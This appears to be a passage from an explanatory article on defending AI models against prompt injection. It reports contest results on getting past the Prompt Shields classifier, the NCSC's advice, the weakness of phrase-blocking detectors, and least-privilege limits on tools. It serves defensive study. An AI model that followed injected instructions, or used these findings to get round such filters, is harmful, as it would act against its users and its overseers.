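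A filter that misses some attacks can also be useful, because it makes attacking take more effort. On the contest's hardest retrieval task, 60% of the teams that tried eventually got past the Prompt Shields classifier on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 17% when all the defences were active. How much this helps depends on whether the attacker has to start again for each victim. An attacker who needs 506 attempts to alter one person's summary may give up, but will probably consider the effort worthwhile if the finished e-mail can be sent to a million people.

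### The NCSC's advice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar conclusion on practical grounds in December 2025. David C, its technical director for platforms research, thinks there is a good chance developers will never be able to prevent prompt injection as reliably as SQL injection. OWASP is slightly less pessimistic and says it is unclear whether foolproof prevention exists.

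David C still recommends measures that make attacks harder, but is wary of blocking known bad phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Shire and Kim's results support this. A simple detector that searched for suspicious phrases caught only 3.5% of the attacks in their main test, yet flagged 23% of the harmless security-related prompts. David C also warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and advises them to look for vendors who understand how their product reduces the risk.

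The centre's main advice is to limit what a successful attack can do. David C likes the rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant that reads e-mail from strangers could not then use sensitive tools, even if every detector failed. Like CaMeL, though, this rule would do little to prevent false summaries.
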